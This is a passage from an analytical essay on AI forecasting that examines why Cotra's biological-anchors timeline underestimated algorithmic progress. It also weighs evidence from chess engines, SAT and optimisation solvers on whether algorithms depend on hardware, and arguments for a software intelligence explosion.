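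The 3.6x forecast is uncertain. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5x a year, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's original settings. The higher number may reflect the faster rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. It also equals the growth in physical compute implied by dividing 10.7x by 3.0x, so it could be a mistake. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the total miss if the forecast was 3.6x, and a little under three fifths if it was 2.5x.

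Updating the growth rates also accounts for only part of the change in Davidson's date. Alexander writes that Epoch's numbers move the date to 2030, but by Crox's own account they move it only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox's lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation, which he cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. He judged that systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and lowered the estimate for that reason. He calls this cut the more debatable of his two changes.

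Kokotajlo also regards the compute requirement as by far the most important input to Cotra's model. He kept her other settings, substituted requirements he found reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. So slow algorithmic progress is one way to explain her late date, but a forecaster could have reached an early date without changing her assumption about algorithmic progress.

Cotra's forecast date can't be scored yet because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Many people now find the 2050s implausible, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. But the later data can test her growth rates.

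### How much of the error came from the markdown

Cotra forecast algorithmic progress of about 1.3x a year, while the later measurement was 3.0x. She started from the 1.7x in Hernandez and Brown's data and reduced it. On a logarithmic scale, her reduction accounts for about 30% of the gap, and the difference between the two measurements accounts for the other 70%. If she had used 1.7x unchanged, her forecast would still have been far too low.

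*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, made such a forecast by taking the 16-month halving time at face value. It calculated a gain of about 160x by the end of the decade, with a range of 100x to 1,000x. Growth of 3x a year passes 160x in under five years and approaches 60,000x in ten.

The table below approximates the effect on dates, assuming constant growth from 2020 and no ceilings. Cotra's middle estimates are about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute above GPT-3. The first three rows use Cotra's price trend and her rate of spending growth after 2025.

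| Algorithmic rate | Efficiency growth | Physical compute growth | Effective compute growth | Twelve orders of magnitude reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3x | 1.9x | 2.5x | 2051 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 1.7x | 1.9x | 3.1x | 2044 |
| Later estimate | 3.0x | 1.9x | 5.6x | 2036 |
| Later estimate, with faster compute growth | 3.0x | 3.6x | 10.7x | 2032 |

Removing the markdown brings the date forward by about seven years. Replacing the measurement brings it forward by another eight, and correcting compute growth by about four more. These numbers depend on the order of the corrections, because each one moves the date less when growth is already fast. The match between the first row and Cotra's actual median is partly luck, since her model had faster spending growth at the start and slower growth at the end.

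Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. The third row supports him, but only because it puts no limit on algorithmic gains. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor allowed algorithms to reduce the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000. At 3x a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years, by 2026. Compute would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes until about 2053 at 1.9x a year. With the limit, the date is the same for all three algorithmic rates, because each reaches the limit before compute has grown by nine orders of magnitude.

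Cotra cautiously assumed both a slow rate of algorithmic progress and a low limit on it, so correcting the rate without also raising the limit would have made little difference. Limits that low now look hard to defend, even though Davidson and Houlden's guess of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is rough.

Alexander blames the large gap between this measurement and the later one on the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By the late 2010s, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious savings, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

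The trend may not have sped up after 2020. Alexander describes the newer numbers as data from 2020 to 2025, but *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Ho and colleagues also found 3x a year in a 2024 study of progress from 2012 to 2023. Most of those years overlap with the period Hernandez and Brown studied. If Crox's figure is based on the 2024 study, Cotra's forecast failed mainly because researchers later measured much the same period on a different kind of model and found a higher rate.

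That makes her mistake harder to avoid than it sounds. She had one suitable study, and rounding its result up by a normal amount would still have produced a forecast that was too slow. But the same paper also reported faster progress for Transformers, and giving those results more weight would have helped.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method behind Cotra's model. He argued that evolution, brains and human engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount another needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but that nobody would predict AI's arrival from the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to reach advanced AI by some route that the model didn't include.

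Yudkowsky also tested her algorithmic rate against history. A halving time of about 2.5 years implies that AI methods became roughly 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, methods from before deep learning should be able to reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false, and it's hard to disagree, because some old methods could not reproduce those results with any realistic amount of compute.

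Researchers can calculate how much compute a new method saves only on tasks that the old method could also do. This is a serious problem for any single rate of algorithmic progress, because an average over those tasks will miss the innovations that matter most. The average could still be a useful guide to the next few years, since progress could be slower than average in a period without such an innovation.

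In Alexander's judgment, the new paradigm had not arrived by 2026. Capabilities had mostly kept improving predictably with effective compute. Models that spend extra compute reasoning before they answer arrived around 2024. He considers them a real change but too small to count as what Yudkowsky meant, though others could reasonably disagree. Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first, so the date would be earlier either way. That argument has held up better than his objection to the method.

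In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky reads the biological anchors report as giving a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive. The report describes one very expensive way to build it, and by the time someone can afford that, someone may well have found a cheaper way. On this reading, the report allows for new paradigms, because they would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

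Assuming a slow rate of algorithmic progress is a much smaller problem for an upper bound than for a central estimate. If the question is whether AI could take longer than 2050, an assumption that makes the answer later leaves the bound valid but less informative. But Cotra wrote that her numbers were most reasonably read as a rough central estimate, and most people used them that way, so an error in either direction matters.

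Karnofsky also says that he and Cotra tend to adjust their forecasts in a conservative direction for "generic 'burden of proof' reasons". Unlike Cotra's markdown for narrow benchmarks, this adjustment has nothing to do with algorithms, and no measurement could show it to be wrong. One reader replied that the burden of proof reverses when the question is how to prepare.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, remarked in passing that the report's algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be more important than the blogger's main criticism, which was that the report did little more than restate the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander has never found the main criticism persuasive, since every forecast takes some background conditions for granted, and advanced AI now seems likely to come before chip progress stops.

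Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that she gave variables such as algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute fixed values instead of distributions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made the same objection, but argued that her hardware forecast was too optimistic. Correcting that forecast would have pushed the date later.

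Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had used a distribution of algorithmic rates, with 50% on Cotra's, 25% on Hernandez and Brown's and 25% on 3x a year. With no ceiling, the table of dates would still put the middle of that forecast in the 2040s, but there would be a one-in-four chance of reaching the threshold by 2036. Cotra's model allowed for early dates by including uncertainty about the compute requirement, but it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as Alexander's estimate of the current median.

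### Whether the miss counts against caution in general

One forecast can't show that markdowns are usually a mistake, but a few others from the same period also suggest it. Epoch's 2023 model reduced a measured 3.5x a year to about 2.3x, and the later estimate of 3.0x is closer to the unadjusted number. The comparison is rough because the 3.5x came from computer vision and the 3.0x from language models.

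Cautious forecasts of hardware and spending did worse. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022, and Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used them to replace some of the inputs in Cotra's model. The median forecast was that the most expensive training run up to 2025 would cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022. Using the tournament's numbers moves the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090.

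These cases are not independent, however, because they all come from a boom in which almost everything about AI grew faster than people expected. A general habit of caution would look bad in any such period, though it would look good in a decade of stagnation. The cases still show that a slow forecast needs as much evidence as a fast one.

Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors all happened to go in the same direction as the large one, which shows how small adjustments can add up. Honest mistakes on several inputs partly cancel because some are too high and others too low, but this doesn't happen when a forecaster adjusts every input towards slower growth. Reducing each logarithmic growth rate by a third reduces the growth of effective compute by a third, even if each reduction looks modest on its own.

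A less charitable explanation is that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer sounds respectable. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, the same distance that AI forecasts proverbially always give. A reader of Alexander's essay suggested that if her algorithmic rate had been higher, some other input would have changed to compensate. This is nearly impossible to test. Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that his own median was 40 years and that other people had used the same report to reach 15 years or less, so the method didn't force people to arrive at 30.

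The case for a markdown also depends on the starting estimate. Cotra reduced a rate of 1.7x that was already too low. A forecaster today could start with the 3x estimate or with MIRI's estimate of 16x to 60x a year for matching existing capabilities, which leaves far more room for a reduction. Cotra's doubts about narrow benchmarks still apply to both, but they are reasons to look for the measurement that best resembles the ability being forecast, which in her case would have raised the rate.

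Crox, who documented the error, also assumed in his central scenario that algorithmic progress would slow. He expected the growth of training compute to fall from about 4x a year to 2.5x by 2030 as costs rose, and he assumed algorithmic progress would slow half as quickly. He included the algorithmic slowdown because the supply of skilled researchers might grow more slowly, not because he thought the measured trend was wrong.

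## The case that algorithms improve only as fast as hardware allows

Crox expected a shortage of skilled researchers to slow algorithmic progress. Another view is that a shortage of compute would slow it, however many researchers there were. This view predates modern language models and comes from the observation that, in older software, algorithms and hardware seem to have improved at similar rates for decades. If better computers made the better algorithms possible, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should expect algorithmic progress to slow too.

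### The similar growth rates

Katja Grace gathered much of the evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) and concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. The individual results vary more than that range suggests. In the table, SAT (Boolean satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, and Elo points are the units of chess ratings.

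| Domain | Progress | Algorithms compared with hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year in competitions | Slower |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | Roughly equal, but very noisy |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | Roughly equal |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | Roughly equal |
| Factoring | Record grew 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
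| Mixed-integer optimisation | Speed doubled every year | Faster |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

"Slower" and "faster" here are based on the assumption that computers double in speed about every two years. On that assumption, the SAT competition results are well below Grace's range and the optimisation results are well above it.

Grace also warns that people tend to report on problems where progress has been unusually fast. Her physics examples come from a report that argued for funding such simulations. In simulations of simplified models of magnets, computers contributed three orders of magnitude of improvement between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms contributed seven. Someone looking for examples of good algorithms will pass over problems where algorithms barely improved, which makes algorithmic progress look closer to hardware progress than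 it is.

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), algorithmic gains in many domains are equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years, but some domains stagnate. Researchers in all of these domains can buy the same computers, so hardware alone can't explain why algorithms improve so much faster in some domains than in others. Hardware could still limit the rate of improvement in the fastest domains.

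### Hanson's explanation

The economist Robin Hanson saw extracts from Grace's report before she published it and thought the match between hardware and algorithmic progress needed explaining. Huge companies improve hardware through coordinated research, while many small groups improve algorithms, mostly by watching and copying each other. It would be odd for two such different processes to produce gains at similar and remarkably high rates by chance.

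He preferred the explanation that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the hardware to explore most of them. As computers improve, researchers can try more ideas, and some of those beat the existing methods. He also considered three other explanations. Digital technologies might simply improve quickly, but plenty of them don't. Better programming tools might help both fields, but people in both fields give them little of the credit. Better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, but that wasn't what he had heard.

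Hanson later added another way hardware could set the pace of algorithmic progress. Researchers may already know a better algorithm that is slower on the problems small machines can handle. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1,000n. The new method is ten times slower on a problem of size 100 but a thousand times faster on a problem of size one million. Nobody would use it until computers could handle problems larger than 1,000, and its adoption would then look like algorithmic progress.

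In AI, exploring ideas takes experimental compute, while adopting a known method depends on the size of the final training run. A developer that cut back on experiments to keep its training runs growing would find fewer new ideas but could still adopt methods that need large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found some innovations of this kind in language models, which were harmful in small experiments but became more useful as models grew.

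By 2013, individual processors were improving much more slowly than before, while chips with many processors working in parallel were still improving quickly. Hanson's explanation therefore led him to expect progress to slow for serial algorithms, which work through one step at a time, and to continue for parallel ones. He expected algorithmic gains to slow "a comparable amount" when parallel hardware eventually slowed too.

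He thought the slowdown would come when power limits forced chip designers to use reversible computing, which saves energy by avoiding the erasure of information. Today's forecasters are more worried about money and construction times, but his argument applies whatever the cause, as long as researchers end up with less compute. Taken literally, his prediction means that algorithms will improve only as fast as hardware allows.

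Hanson also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research before algorithm research, because better hardware would lead to better algorithms a little later. For the same reason, he thought an AI system would be less likely to make huge gains by improving its own algorithms.

### Barnett's version for modern AI

Matthew Barnett applied the argument to deep learning in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He suggests that algorithmic progress could come from theoretical insights that are useful immediately, from insights that become useful only at larger scale, or from experiments that themselves need a lot of compute. Only the last two would explain why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, because algorithmic progress would then depend on growth in compute.

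Barnett concludes that compute may be the most important cause of AI progress even when the immediate improvement comes from an algorithm. He calls this speculative and recommends adopting it "only tentatively". He also shares Cotra's concern that progress on a single narrow benchmark probably overstates general progress.

A reader of the essay objected that a third factor could be driving progress in both hardware and algorithms, such as how fast researchers communicate, how fast the economy grows, or how fast people learn or adopt new technology. If so, hardware and algorithms would improve together without either causing the other, and a compute slowdown caused by expensive power plants would not slow algorithmic progress.

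Barnett found this somewhat plausible but asked why other technologies hadn't improved as quickly, since most of them share the same economy and human researchers. That is a good reply to the reader's examples, but it is less convincing against a cause specific to computing, such as growing demand for computation. A company that earns more from logistics software has reason to buy faster computers and to pay for better algorithms, so a fall in that demand would slow progress in both hardware and algorithms.

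Whether algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates also depends on what counts as hardware. Grace mostly compared algorithms with the speed of computers. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms in modern AI have improved about 2.7 times as fast as the price-performance of chips. Training compute has grown at a rate closer to that of algorithms, but mostly because of increased spending. This fits Hanson's mechanism well enough, since researchers can explore more ideas with any additional compute, including compute from buying more chips. But it implies that people who hold the hardware view should be much more concerned about AI budgets than about improvements in chips.

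### Better algorithms can raise compute spending

The causation could also run from algorithms to compute. After DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, Epoch AI argued that such efficiency would increase spending on chips. Many commentators expected it to reduce demand for them.

One reason is that a billion-dollar training run is more worthwhile when a better algorithm makes the resulting model more capable. This holds only if the improvement still helps at large scale, as Epoch expects DeepSeek's main innovations to do. It applies less to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, because distillation mostly makes existing abilities cheaper.

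Cheaper AI services also attract more customers, especially if AI can replace other things they pay for, such as labour. Total spending rises if demand grows by more than the cost falls. Epoch notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were becoming more efficient. That disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from better algorithms, since spending might have risen nearly as much without them.

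The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000. That share then declined, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch thinks the market may have become saturated and that the same could happen to AI if it stays at roughly the level of chatbots. AI that could replace workers would have a much larger market.

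Compute and algorithmic efficiency may grow at similar rates because better algorithms attract money for chips. This possibility weakens the inference from similar growth rates to the claim that algorithmic progress depends on hardware. If algorithms drive investment in chips, a chip shortage need not slow the algorithms, but a slowdown in algorithms could reduce investment in compute. This can't explain the similar rates in Grace's older domains, though, because improvements in chess programs didn't lead anyone to build chip factories.

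### Chess engines on old and new computers

Chess offers a more direct test, because anyone can run an old program on a new computer or a new program on a slow one. Paul Christiano proposed such a test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for it. The proposal followed a discussion with Carl Shulman, another researcher interested in AI forecasting. Christiano wanted to separate improvements that would have helped on any computer from those that only adapted software to bigger machines.

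He proposed two kinds of match between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the computer it was built for, and the new engine gets only as much compute as it needs to win. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the old engine gets as much compute as it needs to catch up. If the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old computer's power, its algorithms are at least 100 times better at the old level of play. If the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power in the second, the additional factor of 100 comes from adaptation to larger machines.

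A forum user called hippke had already tested new software on limited hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8, a modern engine rated about 3,400 Elo in tournament conditions, would reach about 3,000 on a desktop computer from 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimates that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC.

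Computers in the mid-1990s were already good enough for roughly the strength of play people wanted then, but they lacked better software. That is evidence against the idea that better chess algorithms were useless until hardware improved. Christiano used hippke's results to estimate that modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the actual winner used. Hardware still improved more over the period, since a modern computer would have provided the winner's compute at well under a thousandth of the cost.

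The comparison looks very different if the target is modern play. When hippke ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, on a modern processor against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. About 200 times more compute had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points, from 2,415 to 2,689, while Stockfish was rated 3,630. By this calculation, hardware accounts for 23% of the rating gap between Rebel on its old computer and Stockfish on a new one, and software for 77%.

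Old chess engines gain less from each further doubling of computer speed. In tests with another engine, Houdini 3, doubling the number of positions it examined per move from about 8,000 to 16,000 added 237 rating points, but doubling it from about two million to four million added only 79. Reaching the modern level with old software would therefore take an impractically large amount of compute. Most of the credit would go to hardware if the goal were to match 1995 play cheaply, and to software if the goal were to reach 2015 play at all.

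In a simple model of search, the same algorithm's measured advantage over a weaker one depends on how deep both search. Grace cites an estimate that a chess engine needs six times the speed to look one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately. Suppose a better engine needs only three times the speed. It will then examine 2⁸, or 256, times fewer positions in a search eight moves deep, and 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times fewer in one sixteen moves deep.

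The experiments partly fit this pattern, with a larger gain from newer software at modern hardware speeds. Christiano estimated a 50x gain at the 1995 level. hippke found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel running at modern speed while examining about 1/800 as many positions. However, the two estimates compare different pairs of engines, and Stockfish 13 also uses a small neural network to evaluate positions, so adaptation to faster computers can't explain all of the difference.

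A comparison of two versions of the chess engine Stockfish found little sign that its algorithms had adapted to faster hardware. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. When hippke instead slowed down Stockfish 13, it matched Stockfish 3 with about 30 times less compute. Hardware available at a similar price improved only about eightfold over the same period, so the algorithms improved faster than hardware. But the 30-fold result comes from only ten games, both results come from fast games, and eight years may be too short for much adaptation to show.

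People measuring AI progress face the same choice of target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes the extra compute that old algorithms would need to match new ones from the compute that new algorithms save when matching old ones. It notes that people often treat the two as the same number, though they may differ, especially over long periods.

Hanson's main explanation is about the compute that people need to find a better engine, but even a perfect pair of chess matches would test only how much compute an engine needs to play. Christiano recognized this problem, and preferred to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if creating them had taken more compute than was available to the old engine's developers.

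Neural networks make this distinction more important. One commenter on his proposal pointed out that KataGo, a Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering only one continuation per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. But KataGo's developers had to train it first, and the commenter argued that nobody could realistically have trained such networks on the hardware of 20 years earlier. The finished program would therefore seem to owe its strength to better software, although it also depended on much better hardware.

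### SAT solvers across twenty years

A similar experiment with SAT solvers had mixed results. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran solvers dating from 1996–2003 and 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 200 problems the best solver in each group solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
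|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

Compared with old solvers on the old computer, new solvers on the same computer solved 33 more problems, and old solvers on the new computer solved 20 more, so algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. But new solvers on the new computer solved 122 more, a far larger gain than either improvement produced alone.

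This result would make sense if developers had designed the new solvers for faster machines with more memory. The choice of problems would also partly explain it. The benchmark's designers selected problems whose difficulty roughly followed a bell curve, so most were neither very easy nor very hard. A combined speed-up from hardware and software would reach the middle of that range, and so solve many more problems than either improvement alone, even if the software worked equally well on any machine.

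### Solvers after serial hardware slowed

Solvers also provide a check on Hanson's prediction that serial algorithms would improve more slowly after serial hardware did, because companies have sold solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs since before processor speeds levelled off. A linear program is a problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear limits, such as the cheapest way to meet orders with the available machines. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must also be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

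In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran the best solvers from about 2001 and the best from 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. To isolate the effect of hardware, they also ran old code on both an old computer and the modern one, and it ran about 20 times faster on the modern one.

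They also summarise earlier studies of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver. Converting all of these results to yearly growth gives a rough history.

| Problems and period | Algorithms, growth a year | Hardware, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, CPLEX, 1987–2001 | 1.64x | 1.64x |
| Linear, best solvers, 2001–2020 | 1.12x | 1.16x |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX, 1997–2002 | 1.64x | |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX, 2002–2012 | 1.17x | |
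| Mixed-integer, best solvers, 2001–2020 | 1.22x | 1.16x |

The results for linear programs partly fit Hanson's prediction. Hardware and algorithms both improved a thousandfold between 1987 and 2001, and both improved far more slowly afterwards. But the algorithms seem to have slowed before the hardware did. Between 1997 and 2001, while processors were still speeding up quickly, CPLEX became only 2.3 times faster on linear programs, or 1.23x a year, though it improved more than twentyfold on the very largest models. Koch and colleagues say that theoretical progress on linear programs has been quite limited since 2001, so researchers may have been running out of ideas.

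CPLEX's progress on mixed-integer programs also slowed after 2002, but it would have slowed once the solver had caught up with existing theory, whatever happened to processors. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one new version that was almost ten times faster than the last, mainly because it added cutting planes, extra constraints that narrow the search. A chart of the solver's history labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The version was released in the late 1990s, so it probably accounts for most of the twelvefold gain between 1997 and 2002.

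These jumps are some evidence against the hardware view. Mathematicians had known about some of the cutting planes for decades, and the gain appeared when programmers implemented them well, with the hardware held fixed. Older computers may have been too small to make them worthwhile, as Hanson's later addition would suggest, but it is at least as likely that no one had tried them properly.

Other data show no slowdown. The 13-month doubling in solver speed that Hernandez and Brown reported, or about 1.9x a year, was surprisingly consistent over 21 years. In the competitions Grace studied, SAT solvers cut their solving times on industrial and handcrafted problems by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. These results show no sign of serial solvers stalling, though two intervals are too few to establish a trend and the organisers changed computers before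 the last competition.

Much of the disagreement about progress on mixed-integer programs comes from problems that the old solvers couldn't finish. Koch and colleagues left these out of their 50x figure, although they made up 149 of the 240 problems in the newest benchmark set. The new solvers typically took under two minutes on them, while the old ones failed to finish in a day on the same computer. When the researchers counted an unfinished problem as taking the full time allowed, the speed-up was 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit. A study could therefore find that algorithms improved somewhat faster than hardware or many times faster, depending on its time limit.

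Estimates of hardware progress vary even more. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold improvement in mixed-integer software between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold improvement in hardware over nearly the same years. The similarity of these figures looks less remarkable beside the 20-fold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured by running the same code on desktop computers about 20 years apart. The 570,000-fold figure can't be how much faster an ordinary solver ran when its user bought a new desktop.

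The solver record only weakly supports Hanson's serial prediction. Progress on linear programs slowed, but too early to fit the prediction, and progress on mixed-integer programs continued after most of the gains from faster processors had ended. Koch and colleagues write that "additional speed-up by hardware has gone mostly stale" while solvers are "still going strong". But they do see diminishing returns, because each new idea helps with a smaller set of problems.

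Progress without much more compute is also easier in solver research than in AI research. A developer can test an idea on a desktop computer, and the new solvers finished most of the 149 newly solvable problems in under ten minutes. Someone with a new idea for training language models may need thousands of chips to test whether it works at the scale that matters. So solvers could keep improving through a hardware slowdown that would badly hurt AI research.

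Hanson's prediction about parallel algorithms has been slower to come true for solvers. Koch and colleagues say that hardware and algorithms now help each other less than they used to. The best new methods reduce the number of branches a solver must search, while extra processor cores mainly let it search more branches at once. As of 2020, they knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, the highly parallel chips on which developers train AI. Researchers have since built solvers that do, including *cuPDLPx* (2025), which solves linear programs. It uses a different family of algorithms from traditional solvers, and these suit parallel chips much better. This is the kind of adaptation to new hardware that Hanson had in mind.

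## The case that algorithmic progress can outlast a compute slowdown

Solver developers relied mainly on their own work, so they kept making progress after processors stopped speeding up. AI research also depends on labour, and AI systems can now do some of that labour. An AI developer that can't buy more chips may still be able to increase its research effort by running better AI researchers on the chips it has. This possibility is the main reason to forecast algorithms separately from hardware.

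### More research labour from the same chips

In a compute slowdown, developers add chips more slowly, but they can still change how they use the ones they have. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it can't keep growing this fast for long. Eventually, running more coding models leaves fewer chips for experiments.

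Better algorithms also let the same chips do more AI labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance by 3.2x a year. At that rate, the same chips could run over 30 times as many equally good AI researchers after three years. The estimate is based on the price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a test of graduate-level science questions. Its 90% confidence interval is 1.5x to 6.8x.

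Researchers might also look for different kinds of improvement if compute became scarce. Many past innovations helped most in large training runs, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found them because they were scaling up. If compute stayed scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is plausible, but no leading developer has had to work that way for long.

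### How the feedback loop works

Suppose the number of chips and human researchers stays constant, but someone finds a training method that produces a more capable model with the same training compute. That model can do more of the research, or do it better, so total research effort rises. The extra effort leads to further algorithmic improvements, which make the next model more capable.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If efficiency doubles and the next doubling needs twice as much research effort, the better model has to supply all of that increase. If it raises effort by only half, the next doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades. Progress accelerates without any growth in chips or staff when

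(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the idea-production equation.

Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns or a shortage of another input could still slow progress, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. The condition can also hold while people still do some of the research, if AI's contribution grows fast enough.

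### Eth and Davidson's argument

Eth and Davidson (2025) make the best-known version of this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that comes from better software and needs no additional chips. They ask whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI systems can do all AI research.

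If AI research is fully automated, more efficient software increases the supply of research labour, because the same chips can do more research. Whether progress slows then depends on the return to research. If efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research input doubles, the same chips supply four times as much research labour, which is more than enough to sustain the pace of progress. If efficiency rises by a factor of only about 1.4 (half a doubling), research labour grows by the same factor and progress slows.

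Eth and Davidson put this return at between 1 and 4, based on how quickly software has improved in several fields compared with the growth in research inputs. Tadepalli lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses 1.2. Most of the ranges around these estimates extend both above and below 1.

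The argument would justify forecasting rapid algorithmic progress even if chip supply stopped growing. Its main weakness is that the historical returns come from periods when researchers' compute was growing each year. If some of the progress came from larger experiments, dividing all of it by the growth in research labour exaggerates what labour would achieve alone. The estimate also applies to the period after AI systems can do all the research, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of a slowdown that begins earlier.

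### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They use two known quantities to calculate the value that the unknown one must exceed.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research inputs each grow about 3x a year |
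| ECI points gained when efficiency doubles | 4.5 | The historical relation between ECI and training compute |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | Must exceed 15% | Whatever makes the product of the three terms equal 1 |

The paper expresses the middle value as 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.154, which is the source of the 15% threshold. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and at the 15% threshold, 4.5 points double research effort, which is just enough to keep the pace constant.

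One ECI point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, its tool for having a model write and edit software. Studies at the time hadn't established that AI made engineers faster, so the calculation assumes no speedup from 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

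At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, but the condition requires research effort to double. An uplift of roughly tenfold over the same 16 points would have met that condition.

### How much weight the 9 percent can bear

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and a 2025 experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In a more recent survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Spread over 16 points, those gains are only about 2–4% per point.

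The fourfold gain applies to people's work, but research also needs experiments. If labour had half the weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would only double total effort, or raise it by about 4% for each of the 16 points. The figures also don't quite match, because Anthropic reported the fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8.

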